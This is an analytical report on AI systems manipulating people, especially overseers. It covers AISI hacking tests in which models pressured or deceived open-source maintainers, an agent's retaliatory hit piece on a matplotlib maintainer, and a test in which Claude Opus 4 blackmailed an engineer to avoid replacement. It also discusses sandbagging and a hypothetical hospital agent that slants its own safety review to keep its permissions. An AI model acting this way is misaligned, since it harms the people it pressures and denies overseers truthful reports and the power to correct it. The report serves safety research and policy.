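AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on difficult simulated hacking challenges. Earlier attempts at the challenges had failed, and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Other models simulated the results of Astra's tool use, so it could not harm anyone. Astra went beyond its assignment and attacked simulated open-source projects, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

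The set-up combined a task that seemed impossible with an open route out, two conditions that AISI had blamed in its August report. The model came from a different developer, so the result makes the myNetwork case harder to dismiss as a quirk of Mythos 5. In its October report, AISI adds that several models attempted such attacks in a fully simulated test, Mythos 5 most often.

These tests provide evidence about what models tend to do, but not about whether people would give in, because the maintainers were simulated too. A model that recognises a simulation might also behave worse than it would with real people, or better because it expects to be graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly acknowledges that an absence of observed failures in the company's own tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

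### The agent that attacked a maintainer's reputation

The clearest case outside a test came in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting software matplotlib, rejected a small code change from an account called MJ Rathbun. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets people run agents on their own machines. In response, the agent published an article of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh personally and accused him of prejudice.

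Unlike Mythos 5, which had tried to trick people, this agent applied pressure openly. Shambaugh thought the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the change. The pressure resembled nagging and guilt trips, which philosophers find hard to fit into definitions of manipulation, and a test for deception alone could have missed it.

Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh takes this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern suggests that nobody was typing each message, but the owner could have told the agent beforehand to retaliate against anyone who got in its way. According to the Longterm Wiki's copy of a later post by Shambaugh, the owner came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment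 to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The owner did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether the owner ordered the attack, since both possibilities are bad. But it matters more for the motive premise. If the agent came up with the attack by itself, a rejected contribution was enough to make it target the person who rejected it. If the owner told it to retaliate, the motive was a person's, and the case is closer to ordinary harassment with a better tool. Anthropic (2026) treats the agent as autonomous and calls the case "a real-world warning sign", but the published evidence doesn't settle whether the owner ordered the attack.

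Shambaugh was unusually well placed to resist. He had already recognised the author as an AI agent, knew how the software worked, and had time to draft a public reply the same day. He wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready". The affair also did some damage that the agent could not have planned when the news site Ars Technica covered it in an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. Ars Technica later apologised.

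### From incidents to rates

In these cases, unlike in the persuasion experiments, an agent identified someone whose consent it wanted, chose how to approach him and adapted when it met resistance, all because of a task that did not mention persuasion. This supports the view that an assigned task can be enough to motivate an agent to pressure people, at least on a small scale.

The replay figure of 83% comes from a run that Anthropic selected because it had gone badly wrong, so it does not measure how often this behaviour occurs in fresh runs. As far as AISI's account shows, only one of Mythos 5's 43 runs turned into a sustained campaign against real people. That is about 2%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 12%. This range applies only to difficult hacking tests with the filters off. Such tests reward persistence and finding ways around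 obstacles, and Anthropic considers them unusually likely to produce this behaviour.

Collections of cases from ordinary use don't provide a rate either, because they don't include the number of tasks agents completed without incident. According to Claw Times (2026), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gathered nearly 700 examples of AI "scheming" from posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and found a fivefold increase over the period. People post about agents that do something alarming, but rarely about agents that simply do their job. The increase could reflect worse behaviour, more people running agents, or more interest in complaining about them.

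Cases can also go unnoticed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and missed a group that included a fourth incident, which it found while preparing material for an outside investigation. Bot Mutiny notes that in another test, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, and that the company took two months to detect and report it. Public records of incidents may also get basic facts wrong. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) states that a British government lab developed the AI, which the lab had only tested.

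Both developers stress that the AISI tests ran without the safeguards on their public products. Anthropic says the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That is a good reason not to expect the same from a customer's chatbot, but Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 itself to invited organisations without those filters, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports. No single company was monitoring the OpenClaw agent either, because its owner switched between models from several providers.

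The attempts on myNetwork and matplotlib both failed, so they are weak evidence for the ability premise. Mythos 5 chose its target badly. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the agent would have put the program's users at risk without getting any closer to the hidden data. Its invented reviewer made Demir doubt himself, but he could resolve that doubt by running the code. An official judging a reference letter or an accident report usually has no comparable test.

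## How developers and governments test for social influence

AISI was testing Mythos 5's hacking ability when the model invented a reviewer to win over a software maintainer. Developers have separate tests for influence over people, but they disagree about whether the results should affect a model's release. In April 2025, OpenAI abandoned the view that they should, and Google adopted it five months later.

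### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In late 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. It covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy, each with a scale from "low" to "critical". Persuasion is missing from the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

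Under the second version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to repair.

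OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, but doesn't go through them one by one. It adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentions its support for laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. In its announcement of the change, OpenAI says it will instead rely on its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

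Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion had not even become a "research category", OpenAI's label for risks that don't meet the criteria but deserve further study. He had thought the coverage of persuasion was one of the best things about the framework's first version, because other companies' policies left it out.

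OpenAI counts an outcome as new even if people have achieved it before, provided AI would make it possible for a different kind of actor, on a larger scale or at a lower cost. An AI system that cultivated ten thousand officials at once would therefore meet the novelty criterion. Under a stricter definition, a reader could dismiss every example in the argument from human precedent, because that argument starts from things people have already done by talking and planning. Severity and speed are better reasons for leaving persuasion out, since propaganda rarely kills thousands of people directly and voters can change their minds again.

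Influence over individuals still appears in one of the research categories, "long-range autonomy", which covers a model's ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, including any social engineering the attack needs. Once a model reaches the "high" level in any tracked area, the policy calls for a report on safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend). In that report, OpenAI may argue that AI and human oversight will catch harmful actions. This is true only if the human overseers are hard to persuade, and OpenAI could not learn whether they are from any of the capabilities it tracks.

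### Google's manipulation threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the new threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company had developed new tests for this ability, some with human participants.

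Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of social influence. Google recruited 610 people through Prolific, an online research platform. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a particular position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google then measured how much both groups' opinions had changed and whether they would donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition.

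Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor both did better than the flashcards on most measures. The new model was not significantly better than the old one, and neither came near the "alert threshold" Google sets as an early warning. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation level.

Flashcards are a weak standard of comparison because they only test whether a chatbot is more persuasive than static text, and the argument from human precedent concerns skilled people. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with professional canvassers and champion debaters, the AI systems were clearly more persuasive.

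Google also counted how often the models used manipulative techniques. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than its predecessor, even when it was only told to help someone reach a decision. Google gave this increase less weight because it classes manipulation as a misuse risk, so it mainly wants to know how well the model works for a person with bad intentions. The increase is the more important result for anyone worried about the model's own choices.

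The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the manipulation level exploratory and lists it under misuse. It handles misalignment separately, by checking whether a model can get around basic oversight and use details about its own situation. In one such test, Gemini 3 Pro played a customer-support agent that could work faster by breaking rules, while a separate system checked on it occasionally. The overseer in this test was automated, and the people in Google's persuasion tests were not overseeing the model.

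Google's policy allows the release of a model that stays below every threshold, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to severe harm. This is the simplest form of capability-based safety argument. If a model reached the manipulation threshold, Google would need safeguards and a safety case before releasing it to the public, but not before using it internally. The misalignment rules cover high-risk internal use, but they depend on other abilities, such as stealth. A very persuasive model that was bad at stealth could therefore work alongside Google's researchers without the policy requiring extra protection for them.

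*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a later publication from Google, reports nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In some studies, the AI tried to influence simulated investments, and in others, it tried to influence which dietary supplements people preferred. It was least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another. A developer therefore can't assume that a test of persuasiveness on political petitions shows how well an AI could persuade an engineer to approve a code change.

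King says Google will next examine AI agents and media such as audio and video. The company is taking the subject more seriously. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation, more than to either hacking or weapons of mass destruction.

### A word game and a blackmail test

xAI has a much simpler test. In MakeMeSay, a game devised by OpenAI, one model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret word. It can't say the word itself, and it loses if its opponent guesses what the word is. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model won 8% of its games against Grok 3 Mini, an older and smaller model. xAI reasoned that a model that does badly at such a simple game poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

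This follows only if serious persuasion requires the skill the game measures, and King's results suggest that persuasion is not a single skill. The older Grok 4 also won more often (13%), although Grok 4.20 was better on most other dangerous-capability tests. The game may partly measure how a model interprets the rules. A model that can't trick a chatbot into saying a word might still convince a tired reviewer that a report is fine.

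Anthropic set no threshold for persuasion in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but considered the capability too poorly understood to make commitments about. Its system cards for new models have included tests of what models choose to do to people. In one test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 information indicating that an engineer was about to replace it, along with compromising information about the engineer. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) cites this figure.

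Anthropic designed the situation so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement, which makes the 84% figure weak evidence about ordinary use. Because the engineer was fictional, the test measured the model's tendency to apply pressure but not whether anyone would have given in, which is nearly the reverse of Google's approach.

The research group FAR.AI also tests whether models will try, when asked, to persuade people of things they should not. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and two Gemini models almost always tried on controversial and conspiratorial topics. On plainly harmful topics, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that this rate later fell close to zero with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Gemini got worse.

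These improvements are welcome, but they concern requests that a model can recognise as harmful. An agent trying to get a maintainer to accept its code has usually received a legitimate task, so training it to refuse to write extremist propaganda may do nothing to stop it from pestering the maintainer.

### What governments ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, it names four systemic risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, including attempts to influence high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. This scope is broader than that of most company tests and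 could easily include attempts to influence an official or a senior overseer.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and xAI has signed its chapter on safety. OpenAI therefore has to assess the risk of manipulation for European regulators, even though it left that risk out of its own framework. But the code does not prescribe a test, so developers choose their own methods and decide how much risk is acceptable, subject to scrutiny by the EU's AI Office. A developer might satisfy the code with a large study of overseers or with something much less demanding.

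The British government has done more of the testing itself. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports dozens of studies over two years, with more than 80,000 participants. These studies provide much better evidence than a word game, but they are general research into AI systems, not a test that each new model has to pass. In China, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of risk.

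The table compares the main approaches. "Passing" means staying below whatever level the developer considers dangerous.

| | Ability tested | Target | Duration | What passing permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 framework | No persuasion test required | None | None | Persuasion does not affect the framework's release decision |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Changing opinions and getting donations or signatures | Strangers recruited online | One conversation | Release without extra safeguards against manipulation |
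| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Getting an opponent to say a secret word | A smaller AI model | Up to 15 turns | A finding of no significant persuasion risk |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Willingness to blackmail | A simulated engineer | One simulated episode | Nothing specific, as no persuasion threshold applied |
| EU code of practice | Chosen by the developer | The public or high-stakes decision-makers | Chosen by the developer | Release in the EU, if the other risks are also acceptable |

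None of the company tests in the table measures whether a model can win over a real overseer, or what it could do with several weeks of contact.

### What a developer would have to prove

Dassanayake and colleagues work out how a safety case could cover manipulation. For a model that a company uses internally, they start from a claim such as "this model will not copy its own weights to an outside server", with the allowed probability of failure set at perhaps one in a million per year. The developer then has to rule out each route separately, such as hacking or manipulating an employee into helping.

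For the second route, Dassanayake and colleagues adapt the inability, control and trustworthiness arguments from *Safety Cases*. They think current methods for proving trustworthiness are largely insufficient.

A direct argument that a model cannot manipulate people requires experiments in which it tries to and fails. The experiments have to cover a wide range of realistic settings and targets, and the model has to do its best. Since developers train models not to manipulate, testers may need to use a version without that training or train the model to be manipulative. As an example of a passing standard, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task.

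An indirect argument is that the model lacks something manipulation requires. One list of these requirements consists of awareness of its own situation, the ability to plan over many steps, and "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe and want. This argument is cheaper to test than a direct one because it does not need human participants. It is also weaker, because the list may be incomplete and a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. A model that plans poorly but understands people well could still manipulate someone in a short conversation.

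The argument that an AI system is safe because it can't manipulate people is harder to defend now than in 2025, when Dassanayake and colleagues thought developers could still rely on it. AI systems have out-argued champion debaters and raised petition signing by up to 20 percentage points, so developers can't claim that their systems are unable to get people to do small things. The argument may still hold for acts that could get someone fired, such as handing over a password, but Dassanayake and colleagues noted that nobody had tested whether a model could manipulate people into disabling oversight or giving it sensitive data.

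### No successes in 300 trials

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can get a reviewer to approve something harmful, and all 300 of the model's attempts fail. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below roughly 1%.

A test that can't distinguish a 1% success rate from zero offers limited reassurance about a model that many people use. Over 10,000 interactions, a 1% rate would produce about 100 successes, though the true number might be zero.

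Dassanayake and colleagues suggest a much stricter standard of 99% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1%. To meet it, a developer would need about 4,600 attempts with no successes, or about 6,600 with one. A model that met the standard could still succeed up to ten times in 10,000 interactions.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Confidence | Upper limit on success rate | Successes this allows in 10,000 interactions |
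|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 4,600 | 99% | 0.1% | 10 |

Tests of this size are feasible for short conversations. At 14 minutes each, 4,600 conversations would take about 1,070 hours of participants' time, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues collected four times as many conversations. A large AI company could also test ten different tasks, which would take ten times as long.

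No feasible test could by itself support a limit of one in a million per year on the risk of disaster. If the model has 10,000 interactions a year and any successful manipulation could lead to disaster, its success rate has to be below one in ten billion. Proving that would take about 30 billion test attempts, all of them failures. The developer must therefore also show that one manipulated person can't cause a disaster, which is an argument about the setting rather than the model's abilities.

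The calculation also assumes that the test attempts resemble real use. In a test, each attempt might involve a randomly chosen participant, but a model inside a company can look for the most receptive person. If 1% of people are susceptible, a company with 2,000 employees has about 20 susceptible employees. A model that could identify those 20 would succeed far more than 1% of the time.

It also assumes that the model is trying. A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. If it held back in 270 of the 300 attempts, only the other 30 would be evidence of what it can do, and the upper limit would rise from 1% to about 10%. If it held back in all 300, the test would provide no such evidence.

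To detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, researchers can vary the signs that it is being tested and see whether its performance changes. They can also add random noise to the model's internal numbers. This should gradually worsen the performance of a model that is doing its best, but may briefly improve that of a sandbagging model by disrupting its attempt to fail. Dassanayake and colleagues caution that these methods don't yet give complete assurance. Sandbagging is a particular problem in tests of manipulation because deceiving the testers is itself a form of manipulation.

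### Why realistic tests are difficult

A tester can check whether a hacking attempt worked by seeing whether it extracted data from the computer, and can then reset the machine and try again. People are harder to reset, because someone who has fallen for a trick may be more careful the next time. Participants who know that a study is about manipulation may also be careful from the start. Hiding the purpose makes the test more realistic but means that participants have not fully consented to it.

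As in the persuasion experiments, ethical limits also prevent testers from trying blackmail or long false friendships on real people. These may be the methods most likely to work on a reluctant overseer. Testers can use simulated targets instead, but the result then depends on how closely an AI model imitates a person under pressure.

Some useful tests are still possible within these limits. Dassanayake and colleagues mention an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues (2024), in which a model tried to get participants to click a suspicious link or run some code. Those actions are closer to what a gatekeeper does than giving an opinion on a policy. Phuong and colleagues found that persuasion and deception were the most advanced of the dangerous capabilities they tested, so it is odd that developers have generally put more effort into testing the others.

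Developers also have to decide what counts as successful influence. Google and AISI mostly measure average changes in opinion or behaviour across a group, which suits concerns about elections. But an overseer either approves a request or doesn't, so a small average effect can hide a single important approval.

### Whether developers underrate social influence

The developers have a reasonable case for treating persuasion differently from biological weapons. Google argues that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society can defend itself. It still recommends the same security against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that helps with biological weapons, and it uses these arguments only to explain why it doesn't recommend more. OpenAI's view that the problems of persuasion require social solutions also makes sense for propaganda, because one company's restrictions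 do little when people can get a similar model elsewhere.

The field evidence mostly supports them. Eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed opinions about basic income, and nobody has found a large effect on the 2026 midterms. Linch, who thinks the field underrates persuasion, concedes that industries built on persuasion have adopted language models no faster than other white-collar industries. Programmers adopted the models very quickly once the models became good at programming, so one would expect salespeople and marketers to do the same if the models were as good at sales and marketing. The shortage of attention may explain part of this.

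But these arguments concern mass persuasion. Overseers can't ignore a model's reports the way voters ignore campaign messages, and social defences such as a free press and rival candidates can't help with a conversation that only two parties see. Manipulation also doesn't require a malicious user, as the Mythos 5 incident showed.

Social influence therefore seems underrated when the target is an overseer or gatekeeper, and much less so when the target is the general public. Developers have tested it mainly on the public because those tests are easier to run and because they think of manipulation as something a malicious user does to strangers. There is still little evidence that AI systems could win over a trained, suspicious overseer, partly because hardly anyone has tested it.

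Manipulation of overseers also comes closer to meeting OpenAI's criteria than propaganda does. It could plausibly lead to harm, the AI is a new kind of actor, and some mistakes, such as letting a model's weights leak, can't be undone. It meets the severity criterion least clearly, because persuading an employee doesn't directly kill anyone. The damage would come from whatever the employee had been preventing, which could include harms OpenAI already tracks if the model has dangerous skills in biology or hacking.

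## Safety methods that assume supervised use

A developer whose model turns out to be persuasive can still argue that people will supervise it, so a bad suggestion need go no further than the screen. This argument makes four assumptions:

1. The overseer's judgement is independent of the system.
2. The system's reports are honest, or the overseer can check them.
3. The overseer can withdraw consent and stop using the system.
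4. The system's influence ends when the session does.

All four are reasonable for a chatbot that answers a question about French grammar, but harder to defend for an agent that works in the same organisation for a year.

### A safety review written by its subject

Suppose a group of hospitals has an AI agent that plans staff rotas and orders supplies. Every three months, the agent drafts a safety review of its own work. Two managers read the draft, ask for changes and sign it, which renews the agent's permissions for another three months. Formally, this is supervised use. Now suppose the agent behaves like an ambitious employee who wants a bigger job and avoids lies that someone could catch.

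The managers know about the rotas mostly through the summaries the agent has sent them every morning for months. They have also learned from those summaries which problems are serious and which are routine, so when they open the review, they judge the agent's work by standards they picked up from the agent. If they ask an AI assistant that runs on the same model to summarise the review, it will have the same blind spots as the agent.

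Say there were nine incidents in the quarter, including four nights when a ward nearly had too few nurses. The review mentions all nine, but it lists those four under "data entry corrections" because each began with a typing error. Every sentence in the review is true, and to discover that the heading is misleading, a manager would have to check the records of the agent's 30,000 rota decisions that quarter. At a minute each, checking them all would take 500 hours. Checking a random sample of 100 would take less than two hours, but if one decision in a thousand was dangerous, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

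The managers can refuse to sign the rota, but the wards need one for Monday, and the hospitals no longer employ the people who used to plan it. Some employees deliberately make themselves hard to replace. The agent did not have to, because the hospitals bought it to cut the planners' jobs.

Some evidence supports the fourth assumption, since the opinions people formed in the British persuasion experiments had mostly faded ten months later. But a signed review continues to have influence, because the board quotes it, the next draft builds on it, and a new version of the agent may read it when it is first deployed. In AISI's hacking tests, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

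These failures do the most harm when they occur together. If the managers could switch the agent off without disrupting the wards, they could act on a mild suspicion instead of waiting for proof. They also would not need the agent's summary to be honest if the nurses reported staffing problems to them directly. The managers cannot tell from the document whether the agent is ambitious or has only learned to please its readers.

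### Limiting power instead of intelligence

One response is to keep treating AI as a tool and strengthen the institutions that use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should worry about a system's power, meaning its ability to modify its environment, rather than its intelligence. They argue that growing capability may lead to growing power, which may lead to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can stop a capable system from becoming powerful, so they try to give it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, but want to stop them from turning into power.

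The essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence* makes a similar distinction. It argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Donald Trump may be the most intelligent person in the world. Physicists are better at abstract reasoning but don't run the world. According to the essay, power comes less from scheming than from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. One reader replied that intelligence can still contribute strongly to power even if other traits matter too, and that an AI system that copies itself is already a group.

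The distinction is useful, but it is reassuring only if institutions are careful about whom they trust. The hospital managers gave the agent power over the rotas and renew it every three months, so the agent never had to scheme for it. If authority is the main source of power, a system that seeks more power has a strong reason to focus on the people who can grant it authority.

Narayanan and Kapoor would not defend the hospitals' arrangement. They think requiring a person to approve every AI decision removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving decisions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer measures between constant approval and complete trust, such as periodic audits, access only to what a task requires, and actions that people can reverse. In the hospitals, someone other than the agent would write the review, the agent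 would have no part in renewing its own permissions, and the wards would go back to last month's rota if the new one failed.

Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that people can control AI systems without first aligning them (giving them the aims their developers intend), and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The Mythos 5 incident only partly supports this. AISI stopped its runs quickly once an alarm went off, but nothing had prevented the agent from writing to strangers.

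Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They object that participants in persuasion tests usually lose little or nothing by being persuaded. In the 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, for example, one test measured whether people would give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. The later experiments in which AI beat canvassers and champion debaters don't refute the prediction, because participants were again asked only for opinions and small sums.

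But an overseer can make a serious mistake without acting against their own interest. A hospital manager who signs the review keeps the wards running, avoids an awkward meeting with the board and goes home on time. The agent could therefore still get its signatures even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also confident because organisations try a system on small jobs before trusting it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owner will shut it down and redesign it long before it runs a factory. Such trials should catch systems that are clumsy or take instructions too literally. They are much less likely to catch an ambitious system, which, like an ambitious employee, would do the small jobs especially well to gain trust. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem,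 and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to look for it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay, doubts that organisations will be so careful, arguing that the most aggressive adopters will set the speed of adoption. It gives the example of Grok, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours. Grok's owner briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

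Narayanan and Kapoor reply to worries about recklessness by pointing to markets and regulation. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo ended up ahead of Cruise and Uber, which had worse safety records. They admit that caution was not rewarded in the same way in social media, where it is very difficult to trace a harm to a particular product. A slanted safety review looks more like social media, because if a ward runs short of nurses one night in March, hardly anyone will connect the shortage with a heading in January's review.

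The main drawback of this response is that it depends on many organisations doing their part. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, which requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies. They write that the US federal government is not known for being good at these things and had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as auditing.

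By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were arguing in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and that institutions need "serious reforms" to keep serving their purpose. They also describe alignment as one of many defences. Reforming institutions is more demanding than relying on them as they are, and it may take longer than developing the next few generations of AI agents.

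In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan calls the framework correct unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. METR's November report that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic points in that direction. Kapoor and colleagues think most evidence of this kind comes from tasks where success is easy to verify, and in their own test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote.

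Overseers would have an earlier sign of failure. If managers almost never send a review back, and outside auditors keep finding faults in the reviews those managers signed, the institution is no longer limiting the agent's power.

### Building systems without goals

Another approach is to build systems that meet the assumptions of supervised use. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose one in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would try to explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would track their uncertainty. The design is meant to produce answers that are probably true, whether or not people like them. In that respect it resembles Drexler's adviser, which gains nothing from getting a client to accept its advice.

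Bengio and colleagues want to use the system to help human researchers, including those who work on AI safety, and as a guardrail on any agents that other people build despite the risks. In the hospitals, the system could write the quarterly review instead of the agent. A manager could ask how likely it was that a ward had too few nurses on a given night, and get an estimate from a system with no stake in the agent's future. This would do much to make the reports honest. Managers would also no longer take their standards from the agent they were reviewing, though the hospitals would still lack the people who used to plan the rotas.

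Aguirre uses a looser definition of tool AI. A tool may be extremely capable as long as it does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and people's control over it matches its capability. It could therefore have some autonomy within a narrow job. People could also combine several tools into a larger system and stay in charge of that system.

Gwern objects that customers will prefer agents. Suppose an agent makes one important decision a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour day. If a person spends five minutes checking each one, the checks take 40 hours, a full day's work for five people. A rival that skips the checks saves five salaries for every agent it runs.

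A customer can also easily turn a tool such as a question-answering system into an agent by asking it what to do next and having software carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The post *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* predicts that "a tool smart enough to wield itself will immediately be told to". The Scientist AI itself might still have no goals, but the combined system would pursue one.

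Aguirre expects the same pressure. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he imagines a chief executive whose competitors use AI aides to make faster and better decisions. The executive gets one too, its advice keeps proving good, and eventually the human's job may consist of clicking "yes, go ahead". Aguirre therefore wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run AI, rather than rely on voluntary restraint. He also wants strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, for harm from systems that combine the three dangerous properties. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from it. Liability could make the five salaries worth paying, since the checks may cost less than an accident.

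Caps on computing power would be an extraordinary intervention by the standards of Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay, because they would apply before anyone had shown harm and would burden companies that build the tools as well as the people who misuse them. Kapoor and Narayanan also think such restrictions are brittle, because a single technical breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat them. Aguirre anticipates this objection, arguing that governments could enforce the limits through the supply chain because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. Much of this dispute is about whether advanced AI will keep needing scarce hardware, since Aguirre's caps would be very hard to enforce if it didn't.

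Even if the caps worked, people would give up whatever useful work only autonomous systems can do, and governments would need to monitor computing closely. The plan would be failing if customers routinely connected products sold as tools to software that acts on the answers. A bad sign for the Scientist AI would be answers that drifted towards what its users hoped to hear, which its design is meant to prevent.

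### Treating AI like trusted staff

Employers give considerable power to people whose motives they can't see. They check references, put new staff on probation, and arrange the work to limit the damage one dishonest person can do. Someone who accepts the agent view can try the same approach with AI. In a safety case, this would combine an argument from trustworthiness with an argument from control.

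*Instruction-following AGI* proposes AI systems whose central motive is to follow instructions as people intended them, and to check before doing anything consequential. Its picture of good character resembles a good employee. When asked to increase sales of one product, a good employee doesn't take customers from another, because the boss might not want that. Even an employee who is sure the boss needs a holiday asks before rearranging the boss's month. Overseers of such a system could order it to tell them the truth about its plans. The post concedes that this won't work if the system is deceptive to begin with, and that a system that took its goal to extremes might manipulate people.

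Evidence of good character is hard to get because an honest system and an ambitious one may behave identically while someone is watching. Aguirre compares this to high-functioning psychopaths, who know how they are supposed to behave and can act as if they care. Unlike employers, developers can put copies of a model through the same temptation many times, as Anthropic did with the attack on myNetwork, but the model may still suspect that it is being tested.

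The safeguards are for cases where the evidence about character was wrong. In 1995 Barings, a British bank, collapsed after Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, lost more than £800 million. Leeson also ran the department that settled and recorded his trades, so he could report profits while hiding the losses. Internal auditors had criticised this double role the year before, but the bank's managers left it in place and were reluctant to disturb a trader who seemed to be making them large profits. The hospital agent has a similar double role because it both plans the rotas and reports on how well they worked.

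Separating such roles is in some ways easier with AI, because nobody has to worry about insulting an agent by denying it access to a file. But it is hard to make sure that the second role really is separate. Two copies of the same model with different job titles will tend to overlook the same things, and if the model has a hidden aim, both copies probably have it. Similarly, putting someone just like Leeson in the settlements department would not have saved Barings. A model from another developer would make a better check, though it may have learned from much of the same text. A person who gets information directly from the wards would be better still.

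Many banks also require staff in sensitive jobs to take two weeks' leave in a row, because a fraud often needs daily attention and is discovered when someone else takes over the work. An AI agent is always available, so its overseers would have to impose the leave. For two weeks a year, the hospitals could have people or another developer's system plan the rotas. They would then learn whether they could still manage without the agent, and so whether they could really withdraw consent. Switching to a newer version of the same model would reveal much less, because it might behave the same way and start from the old agent's notes.

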